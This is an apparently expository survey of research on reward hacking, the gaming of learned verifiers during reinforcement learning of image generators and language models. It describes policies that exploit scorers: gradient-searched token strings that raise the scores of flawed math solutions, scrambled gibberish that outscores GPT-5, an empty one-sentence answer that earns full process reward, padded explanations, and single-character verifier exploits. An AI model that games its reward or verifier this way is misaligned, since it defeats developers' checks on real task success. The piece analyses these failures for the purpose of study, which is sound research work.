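Pathwise gradients have low variance, but with a poor surrogate they can move a policy steadily to the wrong place. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) trained four Gaussian policies to find high values of a two-dimensional test function. One policy used score-function gradients. The other three used pathwise gradients, one through the true function, one through an accurate learned model of it and one through an inaccurate model. All three pathwise policies moved much more steadily than the score-function policy, but Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the pathwise method needs either the true function's gradient or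 a strong surrogate.

The pathwise method can also require a surrogate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that direct backpropagation requires a differentiable reward model even when accurate feedback is available. The score-function method could use that feedback directly and avoid a learned verifier's errors.

### The same reward with both gradients

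Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, compared the two methods on the same differentiable reward. They trained a fast "student" diffusion model to imitate a slow "teacher". Diffusion models turn random noise into an image over many small steps. On ImageNet-64, a set of small images, the teacher took 256 steps and the student took 8. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the teacher took 50 and the student took 5.

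The reward measured how similar the student's finished image was to the teacher's image from the same noise. One version used a single pretrained image network, CLIP, and another weighted four networks equally. The score-function runs used PPO, while the pathwise runs differentiated through the networks and the student's sampling steps. For each reward, both kinds of run started from the same model and had the same training budget.

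The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. The ranges are standard deviations across training runs.

| Images and reward | Before training | Score-function | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 35.04 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 35.04 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
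| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.45 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

The score-function method had better FID in all four cases, although the gap for four networks on ImageNet-64 is smaller than the standard deviation of the score-function runs. Tighkhorshid and colleagues list reward exploitation among four reasons to prefer this method. In a pathwise update, every sample pushes the student along the networks' exact gradient, even where a higher score does not mean a better image. PPO follows that gradient only on average, smoothed by the policy's noise, and limits the size of each update.

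But the experiment cannot show that exploitation caused the gap. The pathwise runs used a sampler without noise and, to save memory, cut off the backward pass before it reached the earliest steps. On ImageNet-64 they also used a learning rate a third as large. Any of these differences could affect image quality even with a perfect reward.

FID measures quality, which can be poor because a student exploited the reward or because it learned too little. The COCO run with CLIP ended at an FID of 31.82, no better than the untrained student's 31.45, so the student may simply have failed to learn. A high final reward with a poor FID would suggest hacking, and a low reward would suggest that training had failed, but the comparison reports only quality, diversity and cost.

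The score-function method was also susceptible to reward hacking. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued a COCO run from 20 epochs to 50, the images stayed stable for a few epochs and then degraded. By epoch 35 they had structured artefacts that the reward did not penalise. Since the reward kept rising or stayed high after the images stopped improving, the researchers used FID on held-out images to decide how long to train.

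They attribute this to changes in the image that the reward networks cannot detect. V is flat along such directions, so a pathwise gradient does not move the policy along them, but the noise in a score-function estimate moves it at random. In the 10,000-weight example, with 100 draws per update, the noise in each update is about ten times as long as the useful part. The total useful movement grows in proportion to the number of updates and the total noise only in proportion to its square root, so the two become equal after about 100 updates. Until then, most of the policy's movement is random, and some of it may lower the true reward without changing the score, so the score-function method could be worse in this respect.

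### Comparisons at similar scores

One could test whether gradient access makes hacking worse, rather than just faster, by comparing the true rewards of two policies with the same proxy reward, one trained with the gradient and one without. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) came closest to this test in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They hypothesised that gradient-based methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients.

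One study trained an image generator on 1.5 million prompts to score well on ImageReward, a network fitted to human preferences. One run used a score-function method, and another used DRaFT, a pathwise method from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). That paper had reported that some of its models overfitted the reward and lost diversity and realism. On test prompts, the score-function run raised the ImageReward score from 0.170 to 0.845, and DRaFT raised it to 0.818.

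These scores are almost equal, but the average on a separate aesthetic scorer that neither run had trained on rose from 5.783 to 5.918 for the score-function run and fell to 5.645 for DRaFT. Human raters also ranked the score-function method first of five and DRaFT third. This is the best evidence that gradient access makes hacking worse at a given proxy reward.

The evidence is still weak. Zhang and colleagues added a loss term to the score-function run that kept it close to ordinary images, to prevent over-optimisation. DRaFT also had to use a much smaller batch because it needed so much memory. On a second set of prompts, DRaFT's aesthetic score did not fall (5.279, against 5.269 before training). The aesthetic scorer is also a doubtful measure of quality. It gave another gradient-based method, ReFL, a higher score than the original model, but human raters ranked ReFL below DRaFT, and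 some of ReFL's images had too much detail and high-frequency noise.

Other results point the opposite way. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* compares several methods of training on an aesthetic scorer for up to 200 updates, using FID to measure how far each model's images moved from the original model's. The original model had an aesthetic score of 5.83 and an FID of 216. DRaFT, a pathwise method, reached a score of 10.16 with an FID of 1665, while DDPO, a score-function method, reached 6.68 with an FID of 312. DRaFT raised the score much faster, but the two final scores are too far apart to compare the damage.

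The same experiments include two methods with closer scores. Both aim for a distribution that favours high rewards while staying near the original model, but only one uses the reward's gradient. That method gained more reward (7.90 against 7.20) and drifted less from the original model (an FID of 317 against 1065, although the latter varied widely between runs, by ±587). This suggests that the training objective may matter more than access to the gradient, though drift does not necessarily mean lower quality.

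In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also trained on an aesthetic scorer and used ImageReward as the held-out measure. DDPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 6.83, while ImageReward fell from 0.90 to 0.27. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score to 7.22, while ImageReward fell to 0.19. For each aesthetic point gained, DDPO lost about 0.44 of ImageReward and DRaFT about 0.39. The difference between these rates means little, because the final ImageReward scores had standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.64. The methods differed more in speed, with DDPO training for up to 500 epochs and DRaFT for up to 100.

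Score-function training can seriously damage a model's outputs even without access to the verifier's gradient. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found distorted or duplicated objects under every reward they tested.

All of these experiments change something besides the type of gradient. A cleaner test would use the same noisy sampler and the same penalties for both methods, save each policy at several points in training, and audit pairs of policies with equal proxy reward. Until someone runs that test, engineers who switch to a score-function method should expect more time before exploitation becomes serious, but not necessarily less damage at the same proxy reward.

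### Actors that climb their critics' errors

Researchers in control encountered this problem before image generators made it easy to see. In *actor-critic* learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a network that estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. Many methods for continuous control update the actor by differentiating through the critic. The actor then moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

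Selecting for high scores leads to overestimates even when the errors are random. Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average.

These mistakes can also feed back into the critic's training. The critic typically learns to match the immediate reward plus its own slightly discounted estimate for the actor's next action. If the actor's choice adds an overestimate of 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, the bias can build up to about 1. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger showed in 2018 that such overestimation occurs in actor-critic methods, and proposed training two critics and using the lower of their estimates. Critics that estimate the risk of a safety violation can have similar errors, but in their case the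 dangerous error is an underestimate.

A critic, however, can correct its errors during training, whereas the engineers fit the arm's learned verifier once and leave it unchanged. When the actor tries an action that the critic overrates, the environment returns the actual reward, and the critic can learn from it. The method of Voelcker and colleagues relies on this. It trains the critic only on recent data from the current policy and limits how far each update can move the policy, because the critic's estimates are reliable only near the behaviour it was trained on. These precautions let Voelcker and colleagues leave out the second critic.

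Voelcker and colleagues also tested the same learned critic with score-function and pathwise gradients on 23 simulated control tasks. Even with score-function updates, the critic strongly improved on PPO's clipped objective in the same framework, so much of the benefit came from the critic itself rather than from differentiating through it. The full pathwise method was also more stable than standard PPO. About four in five of its runs reached 90% of the best normalised performance and stayed above that level, around 40 percentage points more than with PPO. Following an imperfect network's gradient therefore need not ruin a policy if new data keep correcting the network in the states the policy visits.

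## What do learned scorers reward when they are searched directly?

Most image and text scorers stay fixed while a policy trains, unlike a critic that keeps learning. Researchers can expose a fixed scorer's errors by searching for the outputs it rates highest, then checking whether they are any good.

Very short outputs can be searched exhaustively. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks every possible one-token response to a prompt on ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, where a token is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 evaluations per model, but two-token responses would take 10 billion. Longer outputs therefore need a search that follows the scorer's gradient or learns from its scores. These searches cover a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, and their results depend on where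 they start and which parts of the output they can change.

### Backpropagating a score into an image generator

DRaFT, the pathwise method from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, treats the 50 denoising steps that produce an image as one differentiable function and passes the scorer's gradient back through them to the generator's parameters. In practice the gradients explode as they pass back through many steps, and differentiating through only the final step gave the most reward for the computing time. Training this way still affected the whole denoising process, and the updated parameters had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

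With 45 animal names as prompts and an aesthetic scorer as the reward, the images improved at first and then became almost identical. A different experiment shows scorer error more clearly. The prompt asked for a mouse, and the reward rose with an image classifier's confidence that the result was a cat. The trained generator mostly kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like textures. The classifier evidently relied more on texture than shape, which DRaFT exposed just by following the reward gradient.

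A bad image can also come from a poorly specified reward, without any error by a network. In another experiment, the reward was the distortion that JPEG compression causes, which a differentiable version of the algorithm can compute without a learned scorer. Too much training produced harsh fine texture and an octopus with more than eight arms, because the reward included no term for the picture's content.

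The experiment closest to a safety check used a classifier that detects sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits, and afterwards it produced swimsuits laid flat. The paper describes the pictures but doesn't measure how many unsuitable images the classifier still accepted, so the apparent success is unconfirmed.

Longer training without a KL penalty can destroy the picture altogether. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) show images that no longer matched their prompts and had degenerated into texture-like noise after 500 steps of direct backpropagation. They also rated images from every fiftieth step with HPSv2, a scorer that was fitted to human preferences and not used to train these runs. Runs without a KL penalty often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially those trained on an aesthetic scorer.

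The aesthetic scorer does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot penalise an image for failing to match it. That mismatch is a fault in how the objective was specified. The noise is harder to explain this way, since no scorer of beauty or human preference should rate it highly. However, Dai and colleagues retrained all of the generator's parameters, while the original DRaFT adjusts only a small set of added weights, so their version may have degenerated sooner.

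In *VARD*, Dai and colleagues propose a method close to the robot arm's set-up. They train a network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, then differentiate through the network. This works even for rewards with no usable slope, such as the size of a compressed file. They also keep updating the network as the generator changes.

### Scorers that overlook distorted objects

After score-function training, Hong and colleagues found distortions including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The effects also varied by reward. Training with HPS, a human-preference scorer, led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while training with an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects.

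To see whether scorers notice such distortions, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image for the same prompt. If ties count as half, a scorer that ignores distortions should be right about half the time. The eight existing scorers they tested were right between 39% and 68% of the time. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher |
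|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

The object detector gave both images the same score in most pairs, so a policy trained on it can usually distort objects without lowering its score. The aesthetic scorer may be worse, because it rated the distorted image higher in 118 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Training on it may therefore push a policy towards distortions, although the images in a pair may also differ in other ways that affect the score.

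Even so, training on these rewards did not always make images less realistic overall. When GPT-4o judged the images, training on HPS raised the realism of a 1-billion-parameter generator from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter version from 0.55 to 0.47. Plausibly, the weaker generator had more to learn from a flawed scorer before the scorer's flaws outweighed the benefit.

Other recent work describes similar damage. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), preference scorers tend to produce recurring styles, colours and templates. Rewards for properties that a program can verify typically do more damage, and backgrounds can go missing or become simplified very early in training. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns after reward backpropagation, and attributes them to optimising the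 same reward at every denoising step.

### Collapse onto one output does not require an error

A policy can lose all its variety even if the scorer is perfect. Suppose three images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A policy that produces them equally often averages 0.8, and one that produces only the first averages 0.9. No average can exceed the highest score, so the policy with the highest average always produces the top-scoring output.

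*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any reward function, an optimal policy produces only top-scoring outputs. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and is not penalized for moving away from its starting point. If several outputs tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal. The result applies only to the optimum, so a training run that stops early may keep some variety.

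Collapse to a single output is not in itself reward hacking if reward hacking requires a fall in true reward, though Jena and colleagues call their lemma the "inevitability of reward hacking". With a perfect scorer, the one remaining output is also the best one. The collapse is a loss only if the designers want variety, which can't be measured by scoring one output at a time.

Small errors in the learned verifier make collapse more likely when the true check returns only yes or no. The robot arm's true check returns 1 for every safe motion, so a policy that uses a thousand different safe motions is optimal. The learned verifier breaks these ties. If it scores one safe motion at 0.991 and the rest at 0.990, the policy that maximizes its score produces only the first, even though the difference is too small to change any verdict.

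The lemma predicts one output for each prompt. But an aesthetic scorer that ignores the prompt gives its top score to the same image every time, which may be why DRaFT's animals ended up so alike. The DRaFT researchers tried to prevent this by randomly switching off parts of the scorer during training, at rates as high as 95%, but the images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues explain that the scorer, averaged over the random choices, is still a fixed scorer with its own top-scoring output.

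Collapse and scorer error can occur together. When Jena and colleagues trained generators on a preference scorer, the images lost their variety of poses and backgrounds, as the lemma predicts. The images also matched prompts less well than the original generators' did, as measured by CLIP, and looked more like cartoons even when the prompt asked for a photo. The lemma does not predict these changes, since a policy could equally collapse onto a good photo. Engineers can tell the two problems apart by checking each output individually. A bad image points to a fault in the score, while a good image that keeps recurring points to collapse.

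The search method can also introduce distortions that don't come from the scorer. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) studies reward guidance, which steers a generator while it makes an image instead of retraining it. Reward guidance aims to multiply each image's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Doing this exactly requires an average over all the finished images that could follow from a partly denoised one, but practical methods estimate this average from a few samples. The paper shows that this approximation makes outputs concentrate too tightly on high rewards within each cluster of similar images, and also fails to favour the clusters with better rewards. This happens even with normally distributed data and a simple quadratic reward, where no learned scorer is involved.

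### Adding tokens to flawed reasoning

Researchers have tested process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, less than models that score only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested three process reward models on mathematics: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventually solving the problem, so the last step's score is used for the whole solution. The Qwen model locates the first wrong step, so a solution's score is its lowest step score.

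Tiwari and colleagues began with simple edits and no search, using the two 7-billion-parameter models. Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a solution changed its average score by at most 0.04, as it should. Edits that broke the logic had less consistent effects. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on average for Qwen, but by only 0.15 for Skywork. Pairing a solution with the wrong question lowered it by 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. (The paper's text describes Skywork as the more reliable of the two on this test, which is hard to square with these averages.)

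Tiwari and colleagues then searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A token is either present or absent, so the score has no slope with respect to it. They therefore replaced each added token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which they could adjust smoothly by following the verifier's gradient. Over 1,000 updates, a separate penalty gradually forced each set of probabilities towards a single token.

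They optimised each string on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and then tested it on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2025. The table gives average scores with no added tokens and with 100.

| Process reward model | 2024, none | 2024, 100 tokens | 2025, none | 2025, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
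| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

For the smallest model, adding a single string to flawed solutions raised their scores almost to the maximum, and the same string worked nearly as well on new problems. The string corrected no errors and consisted mostly of formatting and the connecting words of mathematical arguments, so the model seems to have learned to recognize the style of a solution.

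Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the larger Skywork model is partly robust and that Qwen resists the attack. The evidence for Qwen is weaker than it looks, because the search ended with a lower score than it started with. On the 2024 problems, adding nothing would have scored 0.658. Any text inserted before the solution may lower Qwen's score, or the search may have worked badly, but neither would show that no high-scoring string exists. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowered others, which would keep the lowest score low. With eight solutions in each set, the smaller differences in the table may also be noise.

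They also measured how well the high scores persisted under small changes to the tokens. For the smallest model, the volume under the score surface around the optimised string was 2.2 times that around a random one. A taller peak would also increase this volume, so the result is only partial evidence that the peak is wide. If it is wide, the exploit might still work against defences that flatten the scorer's landscape, such as the one in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026).

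### Resistance to gradient search did not protect Qwen

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using the process reward as its only reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a score-function method that compares several answers to the same problem. They trained against the smaller Skywork model and against Qwen, but not against the larger Skywork model.

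Both process reward models gave high rewards to policies that solved few or no problems. In training against Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. In training against Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. That policy had learned to answer every problem with the same single sentence, which introduced a step-by-step solution that never followed.

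Qwen's scoring rule explains why it could resist the gradient search but fail under the policy search. A solution's overall score is the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a solution with nine steps that score 0.95 and one wrong step that scores 0.1 gets 0.1 overall. The gradient search could only insert text, which does not remove the wrong step. The policy could avoid wrong steps by leaving out the mathematics entirely.

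This also means that the Qwen model scored the sentence correctly. The sentence contains no error, so a perfect detector of wrong steps would also have given it full marks. The mistake was to use such a detector as the whole reward for solving problems. The reward was misspecified, and a more accurate network would not have fixed that.

The Skywork run looks more like misreading, because the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is unlikely to reflect much better reasoning, because accuracy was near zero. It may come from features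 that rewording preserves, such as the number of steps or the kinds of calculation.

The policy could solve few of these problems, so its accuracy had little room to fall and it had little chance of earning reward through correct solutions. The Skywork run therefore shows a large rise in proxy reward with almost no benefit, but not how much accuracy a more capable policy would lose.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

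Reinforcement learning on a language model usually explores fluent text, because that is what the model writes at the start. To make it explore gibberish instead, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the policy's output before the reward model scores it. The scrambler replaces every ordinary token with another, using a fixed random permutation of the vocabulary. Fluent answers therefore reach the reward model as gibberish, and the policy has to learn which gibberish scores well.

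Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained a policy on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using only the reward model's scores, without its gradients or a KL penalty. They then compared eight of the policy's responses to each of 100 other prompts with answers by GPT-5.

| Response | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
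|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled policy, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled policy, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

The high scores must come from particular patterns that the policy learned to produce, not from unfamiliarity to the reward model alone. Random tokens are also unlike the reward model's training data, but none of them beat GPT-5. The scrambled policy's output was gibberish before training too, and it scored even lower. Training changed only the policy's parameters, while the scrambler and the reward model stayed the same.

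Random sampling would almost never find these patterns, so testing a scorer on random gibberish is a poor guide to how it would score the gibberish a policy would find. The best and worst of eight random strings differed by only 1.8 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 if the scores are roughly normal. GPT-5's average is then more than 30 standard deviations above the average for random strings. Reinforcement learning can improve gradually, so it does not need to sample a high-scoring string at the start. If one of eight responses scores −15 and the others score −18, training makes the −15 response more likely, and the next samples tend to score slightly higher.

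The result held when Zhang and colleagues changed the scrambler and the reward model. Outputs from a second scrambler, which read one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, scored +33.64 on average and beat GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time. With a Qwen-based reward model, the random permutation won 92.9% of the time, compared with 1% for random tokens.

The high scores also depended on length. With the second scrambler, the full 2,048-token responses scored above +30, but responses cut off at 1,792 tokens scored only about +7, so the patterns do not simply add a little to the score each time they appear. Training rewarded only complete responses and therefore did not optimize the scores of shorter versions.

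Zhang and colleagues designed the scrambler to expose errors. An ordinary training run has no scrambler and usually has a KL penalty. A policy that starts from fluent text is much more likely to find fluent errors first, such as the empty sentence that got a high score from the Qwen process reward model.

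## When does training raise the verifier's score while true success falls?

A policy can exploit some of a verifier's errors and still improve. Training usually makes correct outputs more common, along with incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, while rejected outputs become less common. True success falls only if the accepted incorrect outputs increase fast enough, and Moya and colleagues worked out how fast that is.

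### Acceptance and the share of errors

Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted outputs that are errors. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, so the policy is correct with probability p(1 − q). It produces an accepted error with probability pq. The proxy reward is p, so training raises p regardless of q.

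Suppose training raises p from 0.6 to 0.8 and q from 0.3 to 0.5. The proxy reward rises by 0.20, but the true reward falls from 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and accepted errors more than double, from 0.18 to 0.40. With p at 0.8, the true reward falls only if q rises above 0.475. If q had risen only to 0.45, the true reward would have risen to 0.44.

To study this during training, Moya and colleagues use *gradient flow*, an idealised form of gradient ascent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The true reward p(1 − q) changes at the rate

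(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted outputs are errors. Under gradient flow p never falls, so reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues occurs if and only if, at some moment, the loss exceeds the gain:

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

As training proceeds, a smaller rise in q is enough to make true success fall despite a given gain in p. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, it takes a rise of about 0.012 in q to cancel the benefit of a 0.01 rise in p. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it takes a rise of only about 0.006.

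### Why the share of errors grows

For each group of outputs, there is a direction in which to change the policy's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be these gradients for correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows under gradient flow exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

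They call the second term *hack bias*, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows.

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task makes accepted errors less likely relative to correct outputs.

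Small examples show how much the outcome depends on leakage. Suppose the policy chooses among three outputs, one of each kind, and has a separate parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so errors become a larger share of the accepted outputs only if they already make up more than half of them. Even then, correctness may rise for a while, because the rejected output loses probability to both of the others. With q at 0.8, correctness falls only when p is above about 0.71.

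Real policies use the same parameters for many outputs. Suppose a single parameter controls how polished a solution looks, and polish is 0 for the rejected output, 1 for the correct one and 2 for the accepted error. The leakage is then 1 and the hack bias is q, so errors gain share however rare they were at the start. If the accepted error has a polish of 0.5, the leakage is −0.5 and the hack bias is 0.25q, so errors lose share however common they were. The initial error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

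Moya and colleagues simulated policies that make a single choice, varying the initial value of q. When q started at 0.1, correctness and reward both improved. When q started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when q started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

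This experiment made hacking about as easy as possible, since the model had already learned to copy the hint. But it shows how completely hacking can replace solving the task, and no one could have detected this from the reward alone.

### Training beside an exact check

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every output exactly. Each problem has a set of access rules that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The language model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

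There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the program can find every *minimal sufficient reason* for a decision. This is a set of features whose values determine the decision regardless of the other features, but would not if any feature were dropped from the set. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason) with recall (the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites). It also slightly penalizes excessive length and stating the wrong decision.

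The 4-billion-parameter policy started with a true reward of 0.731 on access rules kept out of training. After 150 steps of training on the exact reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the same policy on deliberately degraded verifiers. One rewarded *sufficiency*, meaning how far the cited features settle the decision, without penalizing unnecessary features. On the held-out rules, this verifier scored the trained policy at 0.940, while the true reward had fallen to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward ended at 0.639.

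The policy had learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. That explanation had a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, which combine to a true reward of about 0.55 before penalties, compared with 1 for citing just the three. The degraded verifier gives both explanations the same score because both are fully sufficient.

The table compares several verifiers, using the first run with each. It shows the verifier's score at the end of training and the true reward, calculated from the held-out rules.

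| Verifier used in training | Verifier's final score | True reward | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Sufficiency only | 1.000 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only, ignoring reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Each feature misread with 15% probability | 0.515 | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| One access rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 | 5.0 → 3.3 |
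| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The verifier's score is almost useless for predicting true reward. Four verifiers ended with a score of 1.000, with true rewards from 0.667 to 0.865, while the highest true reward in the table came with a score of 0.619.

The verifier that ignored reasons failed differently. Like GRPO, the training method reinforces explanations that score above the average for the same problem. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps they all scored 1 and there was nothing to reinforce. The policy drifted slightly downwards over the 150 steps.

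Random misreading lowered true reward about as much as padding did. But the noisy verifier's score was low too, so its engineers would at least have seen that the run was going badly.

The verifier with a missing rule often gave explanations the wrong score but rarely misjudged which of two was better, and training depends mainly on the ranking. This also explains the result for the language model judge. It gave the untrained policy 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit the inflated scores. But the judge still ranked explanations well, and the policy did as well as those trained on the exact reward.

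So a verifier's optimism is harmful if it applies to some outputs more than others, and if the policy can reach the overrated ones. Padding was within easy reach. The untrained policy already cited five or six features, and citing a few more was a simple way to make the set sufficient. A verifier might be just as generous to an explanation in an invented language, but a policy that never writes one never receives the reward. (This describes training on sampled outputs, which Arunkumar and colleagues used. A pathwise gradient could lead a policy to outputs it had never sampled, provided the score rises along the way.)

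The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. They measured damage as the shortfall in true reward compared with training on the exact reward. Damage was positive in all ten runs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. A shortfall relative to training on the exact reward doesn't establish that the true reward fell below its starting value.

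One variation suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the verifier. Training did almost no damage (0.017) to a model that began at 0.672, but it did 0.087 of damage when the same model had more preliminary training and began at 0.764. Part of this increase may arise because a better starting point could also help the comparison run learn more from the exact reward.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

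*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in mathematics where the verifier with the best accuracy on a test set was the wrong choice for training.

A mathematics verifier is usually given the correct answer and only has to check whether the policy's answer is equivalent. Programs that apply hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but those that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 14% of correct ones on average. For example, a program may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This recovers correct answers, but the model may also accept nonsense that the rules had rejected.

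Fine-tuning a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters improved its performance on answers that the rules had not accepted. Its precision (the share of answers it accepted that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

Next they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each version. To estimate the true reward, they had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with human ones. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate with the original verifier. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, and GPT-4o's estimate later fell steeply.

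Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The best checkpoint from this run, saved before the exploits damaged training, averaged only 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for training on the rules alone and 57.3 for training with the original verifier.

Huang and colleagues then tested both verifiers on wrong answers designed to fool them. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0% and of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. It lowered the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy went on to exploit the fine-tuned verifier with gibberish. A low success rate in such tests therefore does not rule out exploitation, as the scrambled text that outscored GPT-5 also showed.

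The original verifier was also easy to fool, but the policy did not exploit it. The weakness of the policies, which Huang and colleagues suggest as the reason, can't be the whole explanation, since the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned version. The original verifier's weaknesses may have been harder to find, or exploiting them may have brought less reward. A trick that works a quarter of the time is worth learning on a problem that the policy never solves, but it gets less reward than an honest attempt on a problem that the policy usually solves.

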